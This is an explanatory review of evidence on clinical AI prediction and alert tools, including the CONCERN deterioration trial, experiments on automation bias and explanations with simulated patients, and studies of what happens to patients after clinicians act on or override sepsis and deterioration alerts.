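A worried nurse checks the patient at unusual hours and more often than the rules require, and adds comments to the chart. The CONCERN model uses such patterns in the timing and content of nurses' charting to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Every nurse and doctor on the team sees a green, yellow or red icon that updates hourly. Rossetti and colleagues say that CONCERN identifies deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other early warning systems.

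Their trial randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States either to show the score or to continue with usual care. It ran for a year in each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital encounters. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 encounters with the score and in 265 of 27,869 with usual care. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36 percent lower with the score, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 47 percent. Sepsis was 7.5 percent less common, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 percent more common. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Hospital stays were about 9 percent shorter based on the average lengths in the 2024 preprint, although the figure in its summary is 11 percent.

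NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55 percent with the score and 0.95 percent with usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the units with the score. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care death rate gives about one fewer death per 300 patients, which would still be a large effect for an icon in a patient list.

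Another reason for caution is that the analysis counted a death only if it was the first bad event of the stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there counted as a transfer. After adjustment, the group with the score had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected under usual care. This counting rule could explain the whole result only if nearly all of the extra transferred patients died, which is very unlikely, but it could explain some of it. Patients also moved between units with and without the score, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

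Even with these reservations, the CONCERN findings are strong evidence that nurses' concerns contain useful information and that patients benefit when the rest of the team can see it, but weaker evidence that software can detect what clinicians overlook. Yang and colleagues note that clinicians' actions can reflect what they recognize from experience, which structured records otherwise capture poorly, and CONCERN relies on this information. A doctor may learn something new from a red icon, but it isn't a second opinion for the nurse whose charting produced it, just as a score that rises because of a doctor's own test orders isn't a second opinion for that doctor.

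The model also depends on nurses having time to chart. On a short-staffed night, a worried nurse may record less, and the score could then stay green. The trial excluded patients in palliative or hospice care and those with do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate orders, so its results don't extend to many of the patients for whom hospitals use mortality predictions.

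## Experiments with simulated patients

The clinicians in Toronto and New York made their forecasts without seeing the model's, so those comparisons can't show how they would have reacted to a wrong prediction. Deliberately showing clinicians wrong predictions about real patients on a ward would be unethical, but researchers can do it with invented patients or old records. They give every participant the same information, decide beforehand whether the software's output is good or bad, and count how often participants reject the bad output and keep the good. Both counts matter because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error but also discard all the good output.

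Most of these experiments test advice about diagnosis or treatment. One tested a forecast of survival.

### Life expectancy in lung cancer

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave American oncologists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. Of the 70 oncologists who started the survey in the spring of 2023, 51 finished it. They estimated each patient's life expectancy in months. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning, which covers the treatment the patient would want later. They then read the same case with one added sentence, which gave a made-up algorithm's forecast, and answered again.

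That sentence gave a range in months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients (such as "a poor prognosis"), or both. Each oncologist saw all three forms in random order. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33 percent of a reference value, which they took from a published prognostic index and updated with help from lung cancer specialists.

| What the oncologist had read | Accurate estimates |
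|---|---|
| The case alone | 54.9% |
| The case and a comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
| The case and a range in months | 82.3% |
| The case, the range and the comparison | 88.2% |

The gain came entirely from the range in months. Answering a second time can't explain it, because the oncologists also answered twice when they saw only the comparison, and their accuracy barely changed.

But the researchers had centred each range on the reference value. For a woman whose reference value was 21 months, the algorithm predicted 18 to 24, and any answer between about 14 and 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist who copied the algorithm was therefore always counted as accurate. The experiment shows that most oncologists will adopt a forecast from software they know nothing about, but not whether they would notice a bad forecast, because it didn't include any. About 18 percent of the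 estimates made after seeing only the range were still inaccurate, so some oncologists overrode a correct prediction.

The forecast changed only two of their 153 recommendations on advance care planning (1.3 percent) and one of 153 on palliative care (0.7 percent).

The forecast could change few recommendations in the case where it mattered most. For the patient with the poorest prognosis, a man expected to live 4.5 months, 98 percent of the oncologists had already recommended advance care planning and 94 percent palliative care. For the patient with the best prognosis, the figures were 65 and 43 percent, but learning that she would probably live for about three years gave the oncologists no new reason to refer her. The forecasts may rarely have moved a patient across the decision rule's threshold. Guidelines recommend both services for all three patients, so a doctor who followed them wouldn't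 have needed the forecast.

Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have anchored on their first answers, or may have been thinking about limited staff and time. The study's design can't show which explanation is right. Whichever it is, these oncologists, like the hospitalists in the Indiana pilot, could accept a prediction without acting on it.

### Ignore, negotiate, consider or rely

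Treatment advice leaves more room for partial agreement than a forecast does. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians (18 physicians and six advanced practice providers) think aloud as they responded to such advice. The advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that sorts patients with sepsis into 750 states. For each state, it picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), based on which past patients survived.

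Each clinician treated four patients from old hospital records, the first without advice and the other three with it. They could raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

| Pattern | What the clinician did | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not affect |
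|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Kept to their own assessment throughout | 7 | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | Took up some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others | 12 | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | Either followed the advice or dismissed it outright | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Rely | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | 2 | 0 of 6 |

The advice did not affect 45 of the 72 decisions. Half of the clinicians negotiated. For example, one did not object to the small vasopressor dose recommended, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. If a log had only "confirm" and "dismiss" as options, neither would have recorded that decision accurately.

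These groups are rough because each person made only three decisions with advice and the researchers sorted people by what they said. Clinicians who were swayed by the advice but didn't mention it would have been put in the "ignore" group. Some people in that group said the advice had made them doubt themselves, although they kept to their plan.

Clinicians chose the same fluid and vasopressor changes as the model in 42 percent of decisions with advice, compared with 33 percent of the 24 decisions without it. Agreement with the choice that most attending physicians had made unaided fell from 63 to 50 percent. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the advice had simply persuaded clinicians, the decisions that departed from the attending physicians' choice should have matched the model's, but only 6 of those 36 did. Clinicians may instead be combining parts of the model's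 advice with their own plans. A clinician who uses the model's fluid dose and her own vasopressor dose gives a treatment that differs from both the model's plan and her own, so an estimate of how well the model's plan works doesn't apply to it.

Nobody knows which of these decisions were right. Sepsis specialists disagree about fluids and vasopressors, so the seven who ignored the model may have protected their patients or missed something useful. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a preregistered randomized experiment, scores treatment choices by the estimated risk of death among similar past patients. It compares how often clinicians chose the best-scoring treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. Studies of overrides need this comparison, but the score could be biased because doctors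 may have given past patients different treatments for reasons that nobody recorded.

### Planted dosing errors

Researchers at Imperial College London dealt with the lack of a known right answer by including advice that nearly any specialist would call dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a team member playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen.

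The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two extreme over- or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. When the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, 93 percent of the doctors' ratings matched the researchers' labels.

The main question was whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. This 54-percentage-point gap is slightly wider than the 45-point gap between true and false alerts in the TREWS records, but the planted errors were much cruder than a typical false sepsis alert.

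The paper's summary reports that physicians stopped the dose or asked for a senior or second opinion in 92 percent of cases with unsafe advice. The 29 percent figure for safe advice excludes these requests, so the two figures aren't comparable. Physicians had also asked for a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before they saw any advice. That rate rose to 57 percent after unsafe advice, so the advice prompted some of the requests, but many physicians would have asked anyway. The requests still matter for safety because a senior colleague would probably have caught the error. Junior physicians asked for help in 70 percent of cases and senior physicians in 28 percent, but the two groups stopped unsafe advice at similar rates.

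Physicians in this experiment stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 percent of the safe ones. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which is more than any hospital would accept from a tool in use. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians overriding at the same rates would stop about 42 of those and 276 safe ones, and only 13 percent of their overrides would prevent an unsafe dose. Most alerts are false for the same reason, which is that the problems they flag are rare.

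How much stopping the 276 "safe" doses would harm patients depends on what the doctors gave instead. The doctors' own starting doses varied widely for identical patients, so a tool that gave good advice might have helped some patients. But "safe" meant only that a dose wasn't extreme, so a doctor who stopped one and gave a slightly different dose hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

Some physicians who rejected advice were still influenced by it. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians had first prescribed, and the change as a share of that distance did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Among the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, starting doses typically differed from the group's average by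 0.04, so a change of 0.08 is large. Physicians who changed their dose most also tended to ask for a second opinion.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed a dose they had been about to stop. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the nurse might be someone the doctor trusts.

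### Automation bias when the error looks plausible

A wrong diagnosis can look reasonable, which makes it harder to spot than a wildly wrong dose. Clinicians did much worse in a 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA that tested this harder case. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospitalist physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right about 73 percent of the time. The participants worked at hospitals across 13 states and each viewed six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US health agency.

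Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

Automation bias led clinicians who saw the biased predictions to make about 11 more wrong diagnoses per 100 than they would have made alone. This harm was nearly four times the benefit of the unbiased predictions, which matters for a hospital that expects its staff to catch the software's mistakes. On these figures, a tool would reduce overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions were like the biased ones.

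Dermatologists showed a milder version of the same imbalance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment from April 2025. They classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percent, while incorrect advice lowered it by 7 percent. Doctors can also rely too little on AI. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave their own intuition more weight than accurate AI. The physicians at Imperial who stopped safe doses may have done the same.

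The Michigan and Imperial results probably differ because the errors at Imperial were easier to see. A doctor can compare a recommended dose with what she normally gives, but seeing one 82-year-old won't show her that a model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient of that age. Wrong forecasts are more like the biased diagnoses, since a predicted 40 percent risk of death doesn't look absurd for a patient whose real risk is 15 percent. She also can't check the forecast with another test, as she might for pneumonia. If that comparison holds, clinicians would catch wrong mortality or deterioration scores less often than the 83 percent found at Imperial. But this is an inference from diagnosis to prognosis, and Parikh's experiment didn't test it because it included no wrong forecasts.

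### Explanations rarely help clinicians catch errors

Software designers often respond to automation bias by showing why the model reached its conclusion. They expect a doctor who reads the explanation to notice when the reasoning is poor and reject the advice. In the JAMA trial, the researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with the heat map and 2.9 without it.

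With the biased models, the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80, and the clinicians' accuracy still didn't recover. Parikh and colleagues describe the same trial a little more favourably, saying that explanations modestly improved accuracy even when the model was biased. Both accounts can be true if the maps recovered a small part of an 11-point loss. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey, and a bright patch over the bones doesn't make it clear that the model is basing its prediction on age.

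Explanations have had little effect in other medical tasks. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction and 88.5 percent when the prediction came with an explanation. The gain from the explanation wasn't statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier study of sepsis doses by the Imperial group, an explanation didn't significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's advice. The paper also cites an experiment on antidepressants in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

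Explanations do change how people feel about the software. Sivaraman and colleagues' participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they could see which measurements had influenced it, but they followed it about as often. They also found the cases harder when the display showed more information. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, from no advice to the fullest display, so practice or fatigue may account for some of these differences.

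Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, examined whether physicians in the Imperial simulation looked more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe. Nineteen of the 38 physicians had usable recordings from their eye-tracking glasses. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

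The study's design weakens this evidence against explanations. The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them closely wouldn't have exposed the error. Every physician also saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The JAMA trial had such a group, which makes its result stronger evidence.

Hospitals already display explanations with prognostic tools, including TREWS and the City of Hope mortality alert. These explanations may help doctors decide what to check next, but on this evidence hospitals shouldn't count on them to alert doctors to a wrong score.

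### A quiet room and six patients

The physicians at Imperial had no time limit and took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. They made one decision for each patient and never saw the result. They knew that researchers were watching, and the first recommendation was always safe, to give them some initial trust in the tool. Ward staff learn whether to trust an alert under nearly opposite conditions, and no experiment with a handful of patients can reproduce the effect of a night of false alarms. The JAMA trial and the Imperial simulation measured how well people judge advice that they have stopped to read, whereas nurses at Duke mostly ignored their alerts.

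Clinicians in these experiments also don't have to carry out their decisions. Parikh's oncologists recommended advance care planning in 82 percent of cases and palliative care in 70 percent, but they didn't have to find an hour for the conversation or a specialist with an opening. In practice, 40 percent of patients with advanced cancer receive neither before they die, according to figures cited by Parikh and colleagues. A prediction might therefore have a larger effect in a real clinic, by reminding doctors who agree with the guidelines but haven't got round to following them. It might also have a smaller effect, because doctors can put the conversation off until the next visit.

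Experiments with simulated patients also remove, by design, information that only the treating clinician would have. Everyone works from the same file, as in the Maastricht comparison. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would next want to gather more information at the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responds to extra fluid, or use ultrasound. One said they would do this to settle a disagreement with the AI over how much fluid to give. Imperial's mannequin allowed a physical examination, but a mannequin can't turn grey or answer oddly. A clinician misled by a biased model on paper might have noticed the error if she could see the patient, and these experiments can't count such cases.

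## What happens to patients after overrides

The most direct evidence on how real patients fare after clinicians accept or override an alert comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how they presented, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7 percent in relative terms) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. These figures imply that about 14 percent of the patients with a prompt confirmation died, compared with 18 percent of the rest.

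In the remaining cases, a doctor may have dismissed the alert, nobody may have answered it, or a doctor may have confirmed it after five hours, which isn't an override. Dismissals could therefore have been much more harmful than the average for this group, or they could have been harmless, with delays causing the whole difference.

The study also leaves out every flagged patient without sepsis, the group a dismissal is most likely to help by sparing them treatment they don't need. In the TREWS records, about 126 of every 1,000 dismissed alerts concerned patients with sepsis. If prompt confirmation lowers these patients' mortality by 3.3 percentage points, confirming all 1,000 alerts would prevent about 4 deaths. It could also lead staff to treat 874 people for a condition they don't have, or about 210 for every death prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the treatment, because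 a blood test for 210 people is a small burden compared with a death, but several days of strong antibiotics would harm some of them.

Also, confirming the alert may not have caused the difference. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed true alerts more often when patients were severely ill or lacked the typical signs of sepsis. These patients might have died more often regardless of how clinicians responded to the alert. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity, but recorded severity may not capture all the differences between patients.

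### A survival benefit from coin flips

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that a clinician may confirm an alert promptly because the ordinary work-up is already under way. For example, an emergency doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test soon after the patient arrives. She already has the result when the alert fires, so she confirms the alert at once, and she gives antibiotics early because of her own suspicion. With a second patient, the illness may be harder to recognise, the department crowded or the laboratory slow, so both the confirmation and the antibiotics come late. The first patient does better than the second, but the alert may have made no difference to either.

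To test this, they invented alerts for old records of about 663,000 emergency visits in San Diego and Atlanta. Starting when each patient reached triage, they flipped a simulated coin until it came up heads, and treated that moment as the time of the alert. They randomly assigned 60 percent of the patients who had a lactate result above 1 millimole per litre by then to a "study" group, which stood in for the promptly confirmed alerts. Everyone else, including all patients without a lactate result, went into the "control" group. Following the TREWS analysis, they then kept only patients with sepsis who received their first antibiotic after the invented alert and within 24 hours of it.

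| | San Diego, study | San Diego, control | Atlanta, study | Atlanta, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Known lactate above 2 | 82% | 12% | 65% | 12% |

After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and two measures of severity, the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 2.21 times as high in the control group as in the study group in San Diego, and 1.6 times as high in Atlanta. No alert had existed, so alerts can't have caused the difference. It vanished when the researchers also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all, which Adams and colleagues had not done.

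The exercise proves that this kind of comparison can show a large benefit where none exists, but not how much of the TREWS result arose this way. Nemati and colleagues sorted patients by their lactate results, so adjusting for lactate was bound to remove the difference. Their groups also differed far more in lactate than the real ones in TREWS, where 75 percent of patients with a prompt confirmation had a lactate above 2, compared with 61 percent of the others. These percentages may not be strictly comparable with those in the table, which counts patients without a test as not having a high lactate. Adams and colleagues could resolve much of the dispute by repeating their analysis and adjusting for whether each patient had a lactate result when the alert fired.

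Both groups have commercial interests. Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, founded Bayesian Health, which holds a licence for the tool. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a University of California San Diego start-up, and Shashikumar also worked on COMPOSER, the university's sepsis model. Both groups agree that large randomized trials should test the findings of Adams and colleagues.

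### Trials that hid some of the alerts

In a randomized trial, alerts are sent to staff or withheld at random, so a doctor's earlier suspicion can't distort the comparison. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports one such trial, run on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis in early 2013. When the software first flagged a patient, a random number generator either hid the alert from everyone or sent it to the rapid response team's nurse, who had to respond within 20 minutes.

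Of the 286 patients whose alerts went to the nurse, 7.3 percent died in hospital, compared with 7.7 percent of the 285 whose alerts stayed hidden. About 18 percent of each group went to intensive care. Hospital stays averaged 8.4 days in the first group and 9.4 days in the second.

The trial was much too small to show whether alerts save lives. Its 95 percent interval for the odds of death runs from 49 percent lower to 76 percent higher. The trial would have needed roughly 14,000 patients instead of 571 to have a good chance of detecting the 16 percent reduction that a larger California study later found. The alerts were also less accurate than planned, with fewer than the expected 40 percent of flagged patients needing intensive care. The comparison group already received good care because ward nurses had become used to calling the response team themselves. Calls from these units had risen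 from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The trial tested an alert that uses a simple rule and no machine learning. It fires when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert first ran silently on every ward, and each ward then switched to visible alerts at a randomly chosen time. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals expected the patient's nurse and doctor to acknowledge each alert.

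According to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, 3.2 percent of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent of 30,613 on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (95 percent interval, 7 to 23 percent).

The pandemic probably explains much of this discrepancy. Wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when more patients had Covid-19 on admission (11.8 percent, compared with 5.2 percent in the silent periods), so the raw comparison is biased against the alerts. But the estimated benefit then depends entirely on how well the statistical model accounted for changes over time, a correction that randomization is supposed to make less important.

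*AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomized Mount Sinai study of 2,740 adults on four hospital units in New York. On some units, the software sent alerts to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team. On the others, it generated alerts but did not send them, and patients still got urgent help if they met the usual criteria for deterioration. Patients on the units that received alerts were 43 percent more likely to have their care escalated, more likely to receive drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. The units may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were or how many staff they had, and the pandemic ended the study early.

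### Sending alerts to a response team

The health system Kaiser Permanente stopped ward staff from seeing the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement at 19 of its hospitals in Northern California. Specially trained nurses working remotely receive an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8 percent, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. The remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may then start rescue treatment, which can include moving the patient to intensive care, or arrange an urgent palliative care consultation.

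The hospitals adopted the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare 15,487 hospitalizations in which the alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the same threshold at a hospital that had not yet adopted it. The patient died within 30 days in 15.8 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second. After adjustment for illness, season and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the programme (confidence interval 10 to 22 percent).

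The researchers could not work out why. Vital-sign checks, treatments and decisions about resuscitation showed no clinically important differences, and the data didn't show exactly what clinicians had done after each alert. Escobar and colleagues therefore accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might explain the result. But a broad improvement in care should also have helped patients who never crossed the threshold during their stay, although they were less ill and had less to gain. Among nearly 505,000 such hospitalizations, the adjusted risk of death was only 3 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of a change in staffing is harder to separate from that of the alerts, because every hospital in the programme had response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own.

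RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey similarly chose to send alerts to rapid response teams instead of the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse, to reduce administrative work and prevent delays, Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024. When a patient's score on Epic's Deterioration Index reaches 60 out of 100, team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, which Thomas Nahass and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. After the AI tool went live, mortality in this group fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18 percent. Response teams were activated in 37.5 percent of hospital stays, up from 25.3 percent, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

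The extra activations are unlikely to account for the whole drop in mortality. For every 100 high-risk patients, there were about 12 more stays with an activation and 4.5 fewer deaths. To explain the whole drop, more than one in three of the extra activations would have had to save a life, or more than one in four using the adjusted reduction. Teams may also have helped by arriving sooner at patients they would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. The health system was also completing its move to Epic's record software in 2024, the year it extended the tool to all its hospitals.

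Even after the change, 62.5 percent of high-risk stays had no activation. In some, the team presumably looked at the patient's record and decided not to come, which is an override. In others, the patient's own doctors may already have been dealing with the problem. The overall death rate combines these patients with those the team attended, so it can't show whether staying away was the right decision.

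A smaller British study supports the same conclusion. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a district hospital before and after it installed monitors that reported abnormal vital signs directly to a response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence because mortality may fall for many reasons. The number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135, so besides rescuing patients, a response team may establish that some would rather not have intensive treatment.

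### Patients on either side of the threshold

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used another way to find comparable patients, called a regression discontinuity design. At one academic hospital, an alert fired when a patient's Deterioration Index crossed a threshold, and the patient's nurses and doctors then followed a shared procedure. A patient just above the threshold is about as ill as one just below it, but only the first gets an alert. Any sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert and the response to it.

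The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four units between January 2021 and November 2022. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients whose care was escalated by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The researchers found no jump at the threshold in the patient characteristics they measured, which supports the assumption that patients on either side of it were alike.

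The study counted a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest as an escalation, so fewer calls to the rapid response team counted as success. In New Jersey, the alerts were meant to work partly by increasing activations, and at Mount Sinai escalations rose while deaths fell. These results needn't conflict. If an alert brings the nurse and doctor to the bedside early, they may prevent the crisis that would have led to a call. But they may also do the team's job without calling it, which would leave the patient no better off, so a change in calls is harder to interpret than a change in cardiac arrests or deaths.

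If the benefit at the threshold is real, a similar response would probably also have helped patients just below it, since they resemble those just above. Until the hospital lowers its threshold, a nurse who makes an upward override by asking a doctor to review a patient whose score is slightly too low for an alert is likely to help that patient.

### Harm from acting on alerts

The Saudi trial measured several possible harms of acting on alerts. Its adjusted results imply that, for every 1,000 patients admitted, visible alerts led to about 5 fewer deaths. They also led to about 7 more patients starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, between 1 and 2 more patients with an emergency "code blue" call (typically for a cardiac arrest), and between 1 and 2 more cases of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics.

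These harms may come from treatment that the alert prompted. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4 percent received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8 percent when it was silent. During their time on the ward, 80.8 percent of patients with visible alerts started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2 percent of those with silent ones. If visible alerts caused that difference, they led staff to start a new antibiotic for about 9 more of every 100 flagged patients, some of whom probably had no bacterial infection.

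Other results from the trial fit this explanation less well. Patients on wards with visible alerts had slightly more days without antibiotics after adjustment, and fewer of them acquired bacteria resistant to several drugs. The extra code blue calls are also hard to reconcile with lower mortality. Staff may have called for help sooner. Alternatively, the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of the pandemic, which would cast doubt on both the harms and the mortality benefit.

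Alerts don't always lead to more antibiotics. In the St. Louis trial, 32.2 percent of patients whose alert went to the response nurse had a new antibiotic order within 24 hours, compared with 42.5 percent of those whose alert stayed hidden. Kollef and colleagues had no explanation for the difference, and because they compared many treatments, one such difference could easily arise by chance. But the Saudi and St. Louis trials also set up the response differently. The Saudi alert started a sepsis procedure with recommended tests and treatments. The St. Louis nurse first examined the patient, then considered what was wrong and whether the patient wanted intensive treatment. This gave staff a chance to reject a false alarm before prescribing anything.

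Following an alert can also harm patients who never had one, because a nurse who checks on a flagged patient has to leave others. Escobar and colleagues looked for this harm at Kaiser and found no increase in deaths among patients whose scores stayed below the alert threshold. But Kaiser's response nurses had no assigned patients to leave, so the result may not hold at hospitals where ward staff respond to alerts.

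None of these studies followed patients with false alerts, the group that matters most for judging dismissals. Researchers could use the TREWS records to compare patients whose false alerts clinicians confirmed with those whose false alerts they dismissed, counting how many in each group received antibiotics, developed *C. difficile* or kidney injury, or had another diagnosis delayed because the team was treating sepsis. This comparison would also be confounded, since doctors confirm false alerts for patients who look ill. It would at least measure the harm that dismissals may prevent, which the mortality analysis can't do because it covers only patients with sepsis.

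### Why these benefits don't measure overrides

In every study described above, clinicians were free to ignore or reject the alerts, so the benefit came from the alerts combined with their judgment. Even if alerts save lives at a hospital, it doesn't follow that its staff should override fewer of them.

Two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 flagged patients, 200 of whom would die without alerts. At both, clinicians act on 400 alerts and override 600, and deaths fall to 170. If patients whose alerts are overridden get the same care they would have had without an alert, all 30 prevented deaths are among the other 400. The hospitals differ in what would happen to the 600 if staff had to act on every alert.

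| | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts and overrides | Deaths if staff followed every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | 170 | 155 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 170 | 185 |

At Hospital A, 15 more patients would have survived if clinicians had acted on the alerts they overrode. At Hospital B, acting on the overridden alerts would have killed 15 more patients through needless fluids, invasive lines and transfers. A study that compares alerts with no alerts provides only the first two columns, which are identical for the two hospitals, so it can't show whether overrides helped or harmed patients. The trial of CONCERN, the score based on nurses' charting, has the same limitation, although its randomized design gives stronger evidence that showing staff a score can reduce deaths.

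The first two columns don't isolate the alert's effect either. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas introduced training and new procedures along with their software, so some of the benefit might remain if they kept these and turned the software off. An overridden alert can also change care, because a doctor who examines the patient before dismissing the alert as wrong may notice something else.

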